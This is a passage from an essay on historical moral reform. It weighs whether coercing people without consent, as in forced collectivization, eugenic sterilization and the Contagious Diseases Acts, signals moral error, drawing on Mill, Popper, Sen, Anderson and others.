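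Lin's paper set off a long dispute, and as Lin later recounted with a co-author, the *Journal of Comparative Economics* devoted a symposium to it in 1993. Timing is one difficulty for Lin's explanation. Some accounts say peasants lost the right to leave the collectives in 1957, and they did not regain it until the early 1980s, although the famine ended in 1961. The economist Xiaohuan Lan points out that the collectivization of 1955–57 had already reduced output, because peasants who no longer owned their draft animals had little reason to keep them alive and slaughtered them for meat and hide. Li (2011), in *Efficiency of Agriculture Collectivization*, rejects Lin's explanation altogether and argues that slacking was a sensible response to state control of prices and planting, which made hard work unrewarding.

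Other economists put more blame on government policy. In *China's Great Leap*, An, Li and Yang (2001) argue that the government expected so much from collective farms that it moved huge resources from agriculture into industry. Meng, Qian and Yared emphasize grain procurement. The state based its demands on each region's expected harvest and could not adjust them when harvests fell, so regions that produced more food per head had higher death rates. (China also lacked a free press, which the economist Amartya Sen thought would have prevented the famine.) These explanations are compatible with Lin's, since lost effort could have shrunk the harvest before procurement turned a shortage into mass starvation. But they give the right of exit a smaller role than Lin did.

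### Tanzania's villages

Julius Nyerere, Tanzania's first president, started from the principle that nobody could be forced into socialism. From 1967 he encouraged scattered rural families to move into *ujamaa* ("familyhood") villages and farm partly in common. By 1973 about two million people, some 15 percent of the population, lived in these villages. Not all of them had moved freely, since officials sometimes used famine relief as leverage. In 1969 the ruling party banned the Ruvuma Development Association, a group of self-governing villages that was probably the best working example of Nyerere's idea.

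In November 1973 Nyerere announced that living in a village was now compulsory. Officials and militia loaded families onto trucks, and in some places burned their houses so they could not go back. The official village population reached about nine million in 1975 and thirteen million in 1977. The political scientist James Scott, in *Seeing Like a State* (1998), estimates that at least five million people had to move.

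The state milling corporation bought about 106,000 tons of maize in 1972–73 and only about 24,000 in 1974–75, and Tanzania had to import a great deal of food. Drought was partly responsible, and purchases recovered within a few years. The purchase figures also measure what farmers sold to the state rather than what they grew. Still, the moves also did damage by interrupting planting and leaving many families far from their fields.

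By this stage officials in Tanzania had largely given up on communal farming and mostly wanted people to live close together, so the idea of collective farming explains little of what went wrong there after 1973. Moving people against their will to sites that officials had picked in a hurry was enough to do harm.

### The kibbutz

Jewish settlers founded Degania, the first kibbutz, in 1910. Kibbutz members owned almost everything in common and for decades received equal incomes whatever work they did. This was a purer form of collectivism than Stalin required of Soviet peasants. In the 1980s about 270 kibbutzim had roughly 125,000 residents, who made up under 3 percent of Israelis but produced a much larger share of the country's farm output.

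Kibbutz members could leave, and many did. The economist Ran Abramitzky found that educated and skilled members were especially likely to go, as one would expect where everyone earns the same. Those who left gave up their share of the common property, but this did not ruin them. After a debt crisis in the 1980s, most kibbutzim eventually voted to pay members according to their work. They had kept the original arrangement for most of a century, and they changed it without a famine or a purge.

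Kibbutzim are a favorable example of voluntary collective farming, though, because they chose their members, many of whom were strongly committed to the idea, and had help from the state. Also, not everyone they affected had consented, since some kibbutzim farm land that Palestinian villagers lost in 1948.

### Was it the force or the grain?

The kibbutzim make it hard to argue that pooling land leads to disaster by itself. But force alone doesn't explain the famines either. The Soviet government kept collectivizing after 1933 until it had included every peasant, yet the mass starvation stopped. Naumenko, in *Stalin's Famine*, attributes this to changes in the system: the state made its grain quotas more predictable and let families keep gardens and animals, which soon provided most of their income. Tanzania used force on millions of people without seizing grain on anything like the Soviet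 scale, and it had food shortages but no comparable famine. The Bolsheviks had also seized grain from private farms during the civil war, before general collectivization. Those seizures, together with the war and a drought, led to a famine in 1921–22 that killed three to five million people.

The seizure of grain therefore looks like the more direct cause of death, but forced collectivization made the grain easier to seize. Naumenko notes that one collective granary is easier to search than a hundred separate households, and Lan makes a similar point about China, where collectivization gave the government firm control over procurement. Peasants who could leave would have taken their future harvests with them, so a government that wanted collectives mainly to extract grain could hardly make them voluntary. As a result, there is no case of Soviet-style procurement from farms that people were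 free to quit, and no way to say how many deaths were due to the seizures and how many to the compulsion.

The comparison also can't control for scale. When one kibbutz failed, its members could find work elsewhere in Israel. A Ukrainian family that left its collective farm would find more collective farms in the next district. Many peasants fled to the cities instead. Markevich and colleagues found that death rates were lower just across the border in Russia, which suggests that closing the border increased the number of deaths.

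Evidence from the spring of 1930 avoids many of these problems because the same peasants were deciding about the same collective farms, first under heavy pressure and then under less. It does not show how much a voluntary collective sector would have grown. But the government's published figures show that nearly two out of three enrolled households left as soon as they could, almost three years before the worst of the famine.

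## Which moral corrections removed coercion?

Sterilization and collectivization are relevant to only half of the proposed pattern. The other half is that moral corrections have tended to remove coercion. Good examples are the repeal of the Contagious Diseases Acts, England's decriminalization of sex between men, and the requirement that researchers get consent for experiments on people, though only the repeal comes close to being a pure case of removing coercion.

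### The Contagious Diseases Acts

Parliament hardly debated the first Act in July 1864. *Forbidden Ground* (Little, 2018) quotes a diary in which one member speaks at length against the bill, and the committee then goes through every clause without a vote. The Act covered eleven garrison towns, three of them Irish. The police could take a woman to court to have her examined, and a hospital could hold her for up to three months if she was infected. Women who submitted "voluntarily" avoided the court hearing. A second Act in 1866 added regular examinations.

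Women had no vote, and the women the police picked out under the Contagious Diseases Acts were mostly poor. Much of the protest came from women in a safer position. In 1870 Florence Nightingale and Harriet Martineau headed a protest by 250 women, which appears in *The Pamphlet Collection of Sir Robert Stout*. They complained that the Acts put women's persons "absolutely in the power of the police". Josephine Butler called the examinations "medical rape", according to UNC's *The British Contagious Diseases Acts (1864, 1866, and 1869)*. As with George Mallory's letters to the Virginia Colony, it helped that the protesters were not in the custody of the people they criticized.

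On 20 April 1883 the Commons voted by 182 to 110 to condemn the compulsory examinations. James Stansfeld, who declined to argue about health in the 1886 debate, argued about it at length in this one. Hansard records his figures for the more serious class of venereal infections, as hospital admissions per 1,000 soldiers:

| | 1860 | 1867 | 1877 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stations under the Acts | 146 | 91 | 35 |
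| Other stations | 132 | 101 | 68 |

The Acts may well have reduced infections somewhat. Admissions in the stations under the Acts fell by 55, from 146 to 91, before the Acts took hold, and by another 56 afterwards. Stansfeld concluded from these similar falls that the Acts had made no difference, but the second fall was proportionally much larger. On these numbers, the yearly rate of decline in those stations rose from about 6.5 percent to about 9 percent, while in the others it stayed just under 4. It's harder to say whether compulsion was responsible, because the stations under the Acts had plenty of hospital beds for women and the others had almost none. Stansfeld said that women in Glasgow came forward on their own once the city had enough beds, and that disease there fell further than in any district under the Acts.

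Even the Acts' supporters on the parliamentary committee of inquiry claimed only a modest benefit. They estimated that the Acts kept an extra 5.38 soldiers per 1,000 fit for duty, or 269 men out of 50,000. Hugh Childers, the chancellor of the exchequer, believed that the Acts had reduced disease in the army, but he voted to condemn the examinations because he thought police and hospitals could reduce it without them. Lord Hartington, the war secretary, voted against condemning them.

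The government suspended the examinations and promised a bill to abolish them, then dropped the bill in July 1883 to wait for "further experience", as Hansard reports. The later evidence is mixed. *Venereal Disease and the Canteen* (1904) attributes a rise of at least 50 percent in the army's infections to the end of the Acts. *Venereal Disease in the Army* (1905) reports that the army rejected 11 to 16 recruits per 1,000 for syphilis before 1883, and that the rate fell to 9.8 that year and kept falling. Recruits came from the civilian population, so both could be true. Repeal may have done some harm to soldiers' health, but hardly anyone now thinks that this would have justified the examinations.

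### From Wolfenden to 1967

Many of the campaigners against the examinations also supported the Criminal Law Amendment Act of 1885, which raised the age of consent for girls from 13 to 16. Henry Labouchere, an MP who had voted with Stansfeld in 1883, added a clause that made any "gross indecency" between men, even in private, a crime punishable by up to two years in prison. Both changes added coercion, though most people now regard the higher age of consent as a correction and Labouchere's clause as an error.

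Oscar Wilde went to prison under Labouchere's clause in 1895. In 1954, after several well-publicized trials, the government asked a committee under John Wolfenden, a university vice-chancellor, to review the laws on homosexuality and prostitution. Objecting to the law was dangerous for the men it threatened, since it could amount to a confession. Peter Wildeblood, a journalist who had been to prison for homosexual offences, was one of very few homosexual men to testify.

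In September 1957 the committee recommended, with one dissent, that sex in private between consenting men over 21 should no longer be a crime. It reasoned that some private immorality is "not the law's business", but did not say that such acts were morally acceptable.

Patrick Devlin, a senior judge, attacked that reasoning in a 1959 lecture, although he favored decriminalization. He argued that a society needs shared moral beliefs as much as it needs a government, and that its members would drift apart without them. In his view, since a society may use the law against treason, it may also use the law against conduct that undermines its shared morality, and no private act is exempt in principle. He concluded that lawmakers should therefore ask what the society believes, not whether the belief is true. He thought that in a democracy an official's moral judgment has no more authority than anyone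 else's.

H. L. A. Hart, the professor of jurisprudence at Oxford, replied that Devlin had no evidence that tolerating private sexual acts makes societies fall apart. If a society is defined by its present moral code, any change to the code destroys that society by definition, but that is no reason to prevent the change. Hart also distinguished the morality a society accepts from the standards used to criticize that morality. Without this distinction, a society whose members approved of slavery would be right to enforce it. He largely agreed with Mill that only harm to others justifies coercing an adult, though unlike Mill he allowed some laws that protect people from themselves.

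Devlin conceded that there "will be bad laws, bad morals, and bad societies", but his approach gives lawmakers no way to notice that their own society is one of them. Virginia's legislators in 1924 could have passed his test, since respectable opinion was largely on their side. Hart's approach would at least have required them to show that Carrie Buck would harm somebody. Their evidence for that was poor, though a legislature that trusted Harry Laughlin might have accepted it.

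Parliament took up the committee's proposals on prostitution first. The Street Offences Act of 1959 let courts convict a woman for soliciting without proof that she had annoyed anyone, and imprison repeat offenders. Parliament did not decriminalize sex between men until 1967, and then only in England and Wales. The new law excluded the armed forces and the merchant navy, and it did not count an act as private if a third person was present. It also raised the maximum sentence for a man over 21 who committed gross indecency with a man under 21 from two years to five. The criminologist Roy Walmsley later found that prosecutions for indecency between men roughly trebled in the decade after the Act. On the whole the 1967 Act removed coercion, because couples who met its conditions no longer had to fear prison or blackmail, but police enforced what was left of the old law more vigorously.

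### Consent in medical research

The Nuremberg Code of 1947 begins by calling a subject's voluntary consent "absolutely essential", without exception. Read literally, it forbids research on infants, unconscious patients and people with severe dementia, who cannot consent. Banning that research would have been a serious loss to those patients. In the 1940s and early 1950s, doctors routinely gave premature babies high concentrations of oxygen, and about 10,000 babies went blind. A trial that assigned babies to more or less oxygen confirmed that the oxygen was the cause, though none of the babies could have consented to take part.

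In 1964 the World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki let a legal guardian consent for someone who couldn't. Many researchers ignored both the declaration and the earlier Nuremberg Code. From 1932 to 1972 the US Public Health Service watched about 400 Black men in Tuskegee, Alabama, go without proper treatment for syphilis, while telling them they were being treated for "bad blood". After a newspaper exposed the study, Congress set up a commission on research ethics, which published the Belmont Report in 1979.

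The commission based its rules on respect for persons, beneficence and justice. Respect for persons has two parts. People who can decide for themselves must be free to do so, and people who can't are entitled to protection. The second part makes room for exceptions, and American regulations now allow research without the subject's own informed consent in several situations:

- **Children.** Parents give permission, and a child who is old enough must normally agree too. Not objecting doesn't count as agreement. If the study offers the child no direct benefit, the risk can be at most slightly above "minimal", meaning the risks of daily life or a routine check-up. Anything riskier needs the approval of the federal health secretary, after experts and the public have commented.
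- **Adults who lack capacity.** A legally authorized representative decides for them. The Belmont commission wanted researchers to respect a patient's objection unless the study offered a treatment unavailable elsewhere. Federal rules for this group are much thinner than those for children.
- **Emergencies.** Since 1996, researchers have been able to test treatments on, for example, unconscious trauma patients whose relatives can't be reached in time. Existing treatments must be unproven or unsatisfactory, and the patient must stand to benefit. Researchers must consult the community beforehand and tell the patient or family as soon as possible, so that they can withdraw.
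- **Minimal-risk research.** A review board can waive consent if the study would be impracticable otherwise and the waiver does not harm the subjects' rights or welfare. A typical case is a study of thousands of old medical records.

A review board, with at least one member from outside the institution, must approve each of these studies. The less a person can consent, the less risk researchers may impose for other people's benefit. That rule would have stopped Carrie Buck's operation, because surgery carried more than a minimal risk and the state wanted it mainly for the sake of others. She had a guardian, but the board at her hearing had no such limit and could order the operation for "the welfare of society".

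Informed consent is an awkward example of removing coercion, though. The main wrong done to the Tuskegee men was deception, and nobody held them by force. The reform also put new legal pressure on researchers, whose institutions can lose federal money if they break the rules. And its exceptions show that treating people without their consent isn't always a mistake, even when they have no say in the decision.

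### Dropping prohibitions and adding them

In *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, the philosophers Buchanan and Powell use the term "proper de-moralization" for cases where people rightly stop regarding something as wrong. Their examples include lending money at interest, premarital sex, interracial marriage and sex between people of the same sex. Where the law had punished these things, dropping the prohibition removed coercion.

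Law and belief can change years apart. Lord Arran, who took the 1967 bill through the House of Lords, asked homosexual men to show their thanks by behaving quietly. He wanted to stop imprisoning them but evidently still thought they had something to be ashamed of. The word "proper" also matters, because a society can wrongly drop a valid prohibition. Buchanan and Powell admit that proper and improper cases are sometimes hard to tell apart.

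They also describe the reverse, "proper moralization", in which people come to see that something they had permitted is wrong. Their examples include dueling, footbinding, cockfighting and forcing sex on one's spouse. In *Moral Teleology*, Sauer similarly treats "fewer bad norms" and "more good norms" as separate types of progress. Turning a good new norm into law threatens some people with punishment they did not face before.

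Child labor laws are a clear case. Britain's Factory Act of 1833 banned children under nine from most textile mills and limited the hours of older ones. Earlier laws had achieved little because nobody enforced them effectively, so the Act created paid inspectors. In the United States, Roland Dagenhart of North Carolina sued to stop a federal child labor law because he wanted his sons to keep working in a cotton mill, and he won in the Supreme Court in 1918. A few years later a reporter found one of the sons, Reuben, who weighed 105 pounds and said he would have been better off if they had lost. Congress passed a lasting ban in 1938. The ban coerced mill owners and parents, and arguably children who wanted the wages, but it also protected children who had little say in whether they worked.

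In marital rape cases, English judges long followed Matthew Hale, a seventeenth-century chief justice who held that a wife gave her consent at marriage and could not take it back. The House of Lords abandoned that rule in 1991. Wives gained legal protection from forced sex, and husbands who forced them now faced prison. Counting only the new penalty would make a reform that reduced coercion look coercive.

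Animal cruelty laws fit this pattern less well. Parliament made cruelty to cattle and horses a crime in 1822 and banned bull-baiting and cockfighting in 1835. Fox hunting, a sport of the landowners who dominated Parliament, stayed legal until the 2000s. Most of the working people who enjoyed bull-baiting could not vote, and they were not coercing anyone, unless animals are counted. The 1835 ban therefore coerced people who had no say in it and had not agreed to it, but few people today would call it an error.

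### Have values converged on liberal ones?

In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, Huemer (2016) makes the much broader claim that human values have been moving in a liberal direction for millennia. By liberalism he means recognizing people as moral equals, respecting individual dignity, and opposing "gratuitous coercion and violence". He lists nine issues on which he thinks attitudes have moved this way: war, murder, slavery, democracy, women's suffrage, racial segregation, torture, execution and colonization. The murder rate in Europe, for example, fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 now.

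Huemer argues that the best explanation of the trend is that liberal values are true and people are gradually discovering them. Genes change too slowly to explain shifts like the collapse of American segregation laws in the 1960s. Culture can change fast enough, but random cultural drift wouldn't keep going the same way on so many issues in so many countries. If each change had its own economic cause, it would be a strange coincidence that they all fit one moral outlook.

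If Huemer is right, a reform that adds coercion usually goes against the direction of moral discovery, which would be a good reason to distrust it. Other philosophers doubt his explanation. Hopster (2019) argues in *Explaining historical moral convergence* that the history makes more sense if there are no moral truths independent of human minds. Sauer thinks cultures have always shared basic values, so there was not much convergence to explain.

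The warning sign depends on whether the trend is really away from coercion, whoever wins that dispute. The word "gratuitous" makes this hard to check. Huemer says it is difficult to think of an issue on which attitudes have moved in an illiberal direction. Yet over the last two centuries governments have banned child labor, made parents send their children to school, and begun to imprison people for selling drugs that pharmacies once sold openly. One can deny that these are exceptions by saying the coercion was not gratuitous, but then the trend is no longer evidence against coercion as such.

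The reasoning may also be circular, since someone with liberal values will tend to call a reform a correction because it removed coercion. Huemer's best reply is that liberal beliefs don't look like ordinary biases, because holding them often means giving up advantages for one's own group. This is fairly convincing for slavery and conquest, but less so for sexual freedom, where the people changing their minds often stood to gain.

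### Counting a published list

Buchanan and Powell begin their book with ten apparent instances of moral progress. The list is useful here because they did not choose the instances to test a claim about coercion. In the classification below, only people count as coerced.

| Change | Coercion it removed | Coercion it added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Far less of the worst slavery | Masters' power over slaves | Force against slaveholders and traders |
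| Less racial and ethnic discrimination | Segregation laws | Penalties for employers and landlords who discriminate |
| Political rights for all adults | Legal barriers to voting and standing for office | Little |
| Equal rights for women | Husbands' legal power over wives | Penalties for marital rape and discrimination |
| Better treatment of some animals | None | Penalties for cruelty |
| End of the cruelest punishments | Torture and mutilation by the state | Little |
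| Spread of the rule of law | Arbitrary arrest and seizure | More reliable enforcement of ordinary laws |
| Fewer homicides | Private violence | Policing and punishment by stronger states |
| Norms against aggressive war, apartheid and colonialism | Conquest and foreign rule | Sanctions and prosecutions |
| Freedom of religion and expression | Punishment for belief and speech | Little |

Three of the ten changes removed coercion and added little, one only added it, and six removed some and added some. Some of these judgments could go the other way. The fall in homicide may not belong on the list, since Buchanan and Powell say that it might not be moral progress in the fullest sense if people simply became more afraid of the king's courts. Without it, the group of six becomes five.

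The list is also not a fair sample of moral corrections, because Buchanan and Powell wanted examples that most readers would accept. Albersmeier notes in *The Concept of Moral Progress* (2022) that writers on the subject often use examples to win agreement that progress happens, and that they most often cite the abolition of slavery in Britain and the United States. A list of nineteenth-century British reforms would include more factory acts, sanitary laws and school boards, and the share that added coercion would probably be higher.

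Nine of the ten changes removed coercion, but seven also added some, so anyone who objected to every new use of force would have opposed most of the changes. In several of those seven, the new force fell mainly on people who had been using force themselves, such as slaveholders and violent husbands. There were exceptions. The employers and landlords who had to stop discriminating had mostly been turning people away, which is a different kind of wrong, and the men at the bull-baiting had not been coercing anyone.

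## Why might coercing people without a voice go with moral error?

So far the link between coercion and error rests on a few famous reforms, and it could be a coincidence or reflect which reforms people remember. The link would be more credible if there were a reason to expect it. Coercion may hide a reform's harm from the people running it. Those people may also be too powerful to judge the reform fairly, or too insulated from the harm to care. A separate argument concerns irreversible harm, which makes a mistake worse without making it more likely.

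### Complaints that never arrive

In *On Liberty*, Mill argued that people can trust their own judgment only because they can correct their mistakes, which takes open discussion as well as experience. He distinguished trusting an opinion because it has survived every attempt to refute it from trusting it so much that you stop anyone from trying.

Mill's best-known conclusion, the harm principle, is that society may use force or social pressure against an adult to prevent harm to other people, but never just for the adult's own good. One of his reasons is close to the warning sign. When a majority makes rules about how people should treat one another, its members know roughly how the rules would affect them. When it regulates someone's private life, it is guessing what is good for somebody else, and "the odds are that it interferes wrongly, and in the wrong place". Mill called this the strongest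 argument against such interference.

The philosopher Karl Popper made a similar argument about social planning in a 1940 lecture, which leontrolski (2022) reprints in *Karl Popper on rewrites*. Popper imagined a benevolent dictator who wants to know whether his measures are working but seldom hears complaints, because dictatorships discourage criticism. The problem is worse if he is rebuilding a whole society, because the work is bound to upset a great many people for years. He therefore expects complaints and learns to ignore them, including the reasonable ones. That is roughly what happened when officials in Eastern Siberia told Stalin that his collectivization target made no sense for herders and gold prospectors.

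Popper recommended "piecemeal" reform, changing one institution at a time and starting with the worst suffering. The people who suffer can judge whether things have improved, and a small mistake is fairly easy to correct, but only if someone with power wants to correct it. Virginia's sterilization law was piecemeal too. It changed one rule for the inmates of a few institutions, and its backers took a test case to the Supreme Court before using it widely. The state still went on sterilizing people for forty-five years.

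The best-known evidence for the value of complaints comes from famines. Sen (1999), in *Democracy as a Universal Value*, claims that no substantial famine has ever happened in an independent democracy with a relatively free press. Famines mostly kill poor people, and a government can usually save them by giving them an income, for example through public works. Governments that face elections and hostile newspapers have a strong reason to do so. China's government faced neither, and it kept its policies for three years while nearly 30 million people died.

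Critics have looked for exceptions. Myhrvold-Hanssen (2003), in *Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention*, tests the claim against the famine of 1966–67 in Bihar, a state in democratic India. The official count of starvation deaths there was in the low thousands, so whether Bihar is an exception depends on what counts as "substantial". The claim also depends on how "democracy" is defined. *Sen on famines and democracy* (2005) classifies Robert Mugabe's Zimbabwe as a democracy, on the grounds that Mugabe could not keep ruling if the people didn't want him. It also counts the country's press as free in the sense that matters, despite censorship and harassment of journalists, because the newspapers would report a famine.

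A more serious limitation is that voters and newspapers respond to disasters much better than to slow, routine harm. Sen himself, writing with the economist Jean Drèze, pointed out that India's ordinary death rate was so much higher than China's that the difference amounted to more deaths every eight years or so than China's famine had caused. Virginia sterilized fewer than 200 people a year on average, which is easy for a free press to overlook.

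Sen also gives the more hopeful example of Kerala, an Indian state where the fertility rate had fallen without coercion to 1.7 children per woman by the late 1990s. The rate was 1.9 in China, where the state punished couples for having too many children. Sen credits public discussion in Kerala, helped by high literacy among women. Kerala was unusual in other ways, so this doesn't prove that discussion would have worked as well everywhere, but it is evidence against the West European economist's view that birth control in India had to be compulsory.

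Lost information explains the famines better than it explains the sterilizations. People who leave give planners the same information as people who complain, and the Soviet government got plenty of it in the spring of 1930. (Lin made a different argument about China's collectives. He thought the threat of leaving kept other members working.) But in Sweden the government received the information through the parliamentary ombudsman and did little about it for decades.

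### What power does to judgment

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson thinks powerful people can misjudge a practice even when the facts are in front of them. In the Prindle Institute for Ethics' 2018 podcast *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson*, she argues that people who can impose rules on others end up with moral beliefs that suit themselves. American slaveholders wrote volumes claiming that slaves were happier than wage workers in the North. Anderson replies that slaves kept escaping north, while free workers were not going south to ask to be enslaved.

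Some of slavery's opponents were biased too. The eighteenth-century French philosopher Condorcet wanted women to have equal rights immediately because he thought the law was violating their rights. He thought the law was violating slaves' rights too, yet his plan would have kept most of them in slavery for decades. Anderson sees this difference as a sign of bias.

Anderson's remedy is what she calls contention, in which people at the bottom complain, petition, run away, break tools and generally make it impossible to carry on as before. She compares this to a double-blind drug trial, because both make a conclusion more reliable without guaranteeing that it is true. After emancipation, contention also changed what people understood by freedom. In *The Quest for Free Labor*, Anderson (2014) argues that freed people in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States who disputed the terms of their new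 work won more freedom than many white abolitionists' principles would have given them.

Anderson (2023), in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, recommends judging a moral change by the process that produced it, without assuming at the start which outcome was right. The warning sign is attractive for the same reason. But contention is hard to interpret as evidence. In the 1950s tens of thousands of white southerners organized against school desegregation, which was certainly contention. Anderson could rightly answer that they were defending their own power, but then we need to know who is oppressed before we can treat a protest as evidence. Some groups also can't contend at all. Small children in cotton mills and cattle on their way to market got legal protection largely because other people argued for it.

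In *Institutions, Beliefs and Ethics*, a 2007 paper on eugenics, Buchanan puts more of the blame on the public's misplaced trust in people with scientific credentials who were biased, self-interested or working outside their field. (Harry Laughlin, who gave expert evidence about Carrie Buck without meeting her, is a good example.) Buchanan also denies that eugenicists had simply stopped believing in rights. According to the philosopher Phil Reed's summary in a 2020 online discussion of the paper, Buchanan thinks they got around rights by saying that society faced a catastrophe in which rights had to give way, that it was defending itself, or that the people they sterilized didn't have the rights in question.

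If Buchanan is right, coercion and factual error go together because a program that overrides people's rights, unlike a voluntary one, needs an emergency, an enemy or an inferior class of people to justify it. Its backers have a motive to find one, and finding one isn't hard. In *Naturalizing Moral Regression*, Buchanan and Powell argue that normal cognitive biases, combined with bad ways of sharing knowledge, can convince people that they face harsh threats when they don't.

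Reed doubted that eugenicists really believed in the catastrophe and suspected it was a rationalization. *Knowing what justice means and being committed to it*, a reply to a related argument of Buchanan's, similarly asks how well someone can understand justice while being blind to actual injustice. But coercion can serve as a warning sign whether the false belief or the wish to coerce came first, as long as they tend to appear together.

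Stephen Kershnar, another philosopher, thought Buchanan overcomplicated the issue. Like Beroe in the Astral Codex Ten dialogue, he held that the moral problem with coercive eugenics was simply the coercion. States already use incentives to encourage education and healthy choices, so he saw no objection in principle to using them for eugenics. *Genomic emancipation contra eugenics* calls this kind of diagnosis shallow because eugenicists mostly didn't set out to be coercive. This diagnosis also leaves out the eugenicists' bad genetics.

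Buchanan wants institutions that are better at deciding whom to trust, but Kershnar also found no argument that such institutions would have stopped eugenics. This complaint is harder to answer, because someone has to decide which ideas are dangerous enough to need extra scrutiny, and in the 1920s many of the obvious candidates for that job were eugenicists.

### When somebody else pays

Virginia's legislators seem to have been more careful when they thought a sterilization law might reach people like themselves. They rejected Priddy's first bill but later passed one that covered only inmates of state institutions. Money was also tighter by then, which may have contributed to the change, but the difference is what one would expect if people take more risks when others would bear the harm.

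Suppose a reformer gains 10 units of satisfaction and reputation if a program works, and the program does 30 units of harm if it fails. A reformer who would suffer all the harm should go ahead only if the program is at least 75 percent likely to work. One who would suffer a tenth of the harm breaks even at about 23 percent. A program with a chance of success between those figures would go ahead only because others suffer most of the harm. Reformers who are shielded from the harm also have less reason to find out the real chance of success. If the people who would be harmed could refuse, they would do some of that checking.

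The trouble with this argument is that having something to lose from a reform distorts judgment too. Slaveholders had a great deal to lose from abolition, which was a large part of why they wrote so many volumes defending slavery. Having something at stake makes people cautious but not necessarily accurate, and it leads them to reject good reforms along with bad ones. Willingness to suffer for a cause doesn't protect much against error either. Many leading Bolsheviks had been imprisoned or exiled for their beliefs before they took power, and they went on to imprison and exile others.

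### Harm that nobody can undo

Irreversibility matters even to someone who is fairly sure that a reform is right. Suppose a government is 80 percent confident in a compulsory program that would do 100 units of good if it is right and 200 units of permanent harm if it is wrong. The government could wait ten years, by which time it will know the answer, and lose a fifth of the benefit. Or it could start now with a version that it can stop and mostly undo, which would reduce the harm from a mistake to 40 units.

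| Choice | If the reform is right | If it is wrong | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Impose the permanent version now | +100 | −200 | +40 |
| Wait, then decide | +80 | 0 | +64 |
| Start with a reversible version | +100 | −40 | +72 |

The permanent version has a positive expected value, so a government that considered only that option would adopt it, even though both alternatives are better. With these numbers, the government would need to be about 91 percent confident for acting at once to be better than waiting.

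The result depends on how much is lost by waiting. If a ten-year delay would destroy more than half the benefit, imposing the permanent version now is better than waiting, even at 80 percent confidence. This helps explain why defenders of irreversible programs, such as Holmes and Ehrlich, so often claim an emergency. The example also assumes that the government learns something while it waits. It may learn nothing if it has silenced the people who could tell it that it is wrong.

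Consent lets the person who bears the risk decide whether to take it. A sterilization is just as permanent when the patient asks for it, but in that case the person who may regret it made the decision. When the state decides, a later change of policy does the patient very little good. Virginia apologized for its forced sterilizations in 2002, nineteen years after Carrie Buck died.

This argument supports being more careful with permanent, unconsented harm, but it doesn't show that reforms that cause such harm are mistaken more often. Part of the historical pattern may exist only because people remember permanent mistakes better than the ones governments quietly reversed.

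### What a consent rule protects

Requiring consent favors people who are already doing well, even though it sounds neutral. If every landowner must agree to a land reform, any one of them can block it. Several Latin American countries freed their slaves gradually, which Anderson explains was meant to win the owners' cooperation. Under Brazil's law of 1871, children born to enslaved mothers were legally free, but the mother's owner could keep them working until they were 21. The owners' agreement mattered a great deal, although nobody had asked the slaves whether they agreed to slavery.

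Alexander (2024), in *We can work it out*, raises a related objection to Popper. Each possible set of policies is like a point on a landscape, where height stands for how well a society works. A society that takes only small uphill steps will stop on the first hill it climbs, even if there is a mountain across the valley. Alexander accepts that nobody knows enough to redesign a whole society, and cites the Soviet Union's failures as evidence, but he thinks a government can still tackle a group of connected problems together. Consent rules are even more restrictive than Popper's advice, because they can rule out a step that helps almost everyone if it makes one person worse off.

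Doing nothing can also harm people who never agreed to it. If ratepayers in a Victorian town voted down a sewer, their poorer neighbors remained exposed to cholera. Mill accepted that people can harm others by inaction and that society may sometimes force them to act, though he thought such compulsion should be the exception.

These are strong objections to a rule that forbids coercion without consent. They are weaker objections to treating such coercion as a warning sign, if people look for it in the existing practice as well as in the reform. Slavery coerced far more people without a voice than any plan for ending it would have, and Kant's reason for allowing force against those who obstruct other people's freedom applies most easily to cases like slavery.

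Persuasion can also lead to disaster. In 1856 and 1857 a large part of the Xhosa people, in what is now South Africa, killed their cattle and destroyed their grain because of a prophecy that the dead would rise and bring new herds. Historians estimate that about 400,000 cattle were killed and some 40,000 people starved. Believers pressured those who held out, but most people seem to have acted out of conviction, so a test for coercion would have given little warning. Still, persuasion has one safeguard that force lacks. Priddy had to convince only a board and some judges, but someone who relies on persuasion has to convince the people who will be hurt, and they have the most reason to check whether the claims are true.

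### Whose consent counts

Mill limited the harm principle to adults who can improve through free discussion. He excluded children, as nearly everyone would, but he also excluded whole societies by likening them to children. "Despotism is a legitimate mode of government in dealing with barbarians", he wrote, provided it aims at their improvement and actually achieves it. Mill had worked for thirty-five years for the East India Company, which governed much of India.

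Mill's exception for barbarians has the same structure as the harm principle's ordinary cases, but the ruler decides whether the other party's refusal counts. A government that classes people as barbarians can coerce them for their own good without breaking Mill's rule. Virginia used the label "feeble-minded" in much the same way. Kershnar's position has a similar gap. He thinks coercion is what was wrong with eugenics, but he also defends sterilizing people with severe cognitive disabilities, partly because they cannot validly consent to becoming pregnant. Some people really can't consent, so any rule against coercion needs an exception for them. But the exception is safe only if someone other than the reformer decides who falls under it, and if people classed as unable to consent get more protection as a result, as they now do in medical research.

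Mill was much more careful about the Mormons of Utah. He strongly disapproved of polygamy, which he thought chained one half of the community for the benefit of the other, but when a writer proposed a "civilizade" to stamp it out, Mill replied that no community "has a right to force another to be civilised". He thought the women had entered these marriages about as voluntarily as other women entered theirs, and he noted that the Mormons had moved to a remote place to live by their own rules. In his view, outsiders could send missionaries but should otherwise leave the Mormons alone, as long as they attacked nobody, they let dissatisfied members leave, and the people suffering under the system didn't ask for help.

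Indians should probably have had the benefit of the same test. The test has a weakness, since a girl raised in a polygamous settlement may have had little idea that she could leave or ask for help. But it does at least take into account the wishes of the people affected. The US Congress gave those wishes less weight. Women in Utah had been voting since 1870, and thousands of them had publicly defended polygamy. In 1887 Congress passed a harsher law against polygamy that also took the vote away from Utah's women.

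## Does abolition enforced by war refute the warning sign?

The abolition of slavery is the favorite example of writers on moral progress, and in the United States it took the country's bloodiest war. The 1860 census counted 3,953,760 enslaved people, and most of their owners had no intention of freeing them. In 1862 Abraham Lincoln offered federal money to the slave states that had stayed in the Union if they freed their slaves gradually, and most of their congressmen rejected the offer. Anyone who relied on the warning sign would have had good reason to suspect that forced emancipation was a mistake.

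### What the war cost

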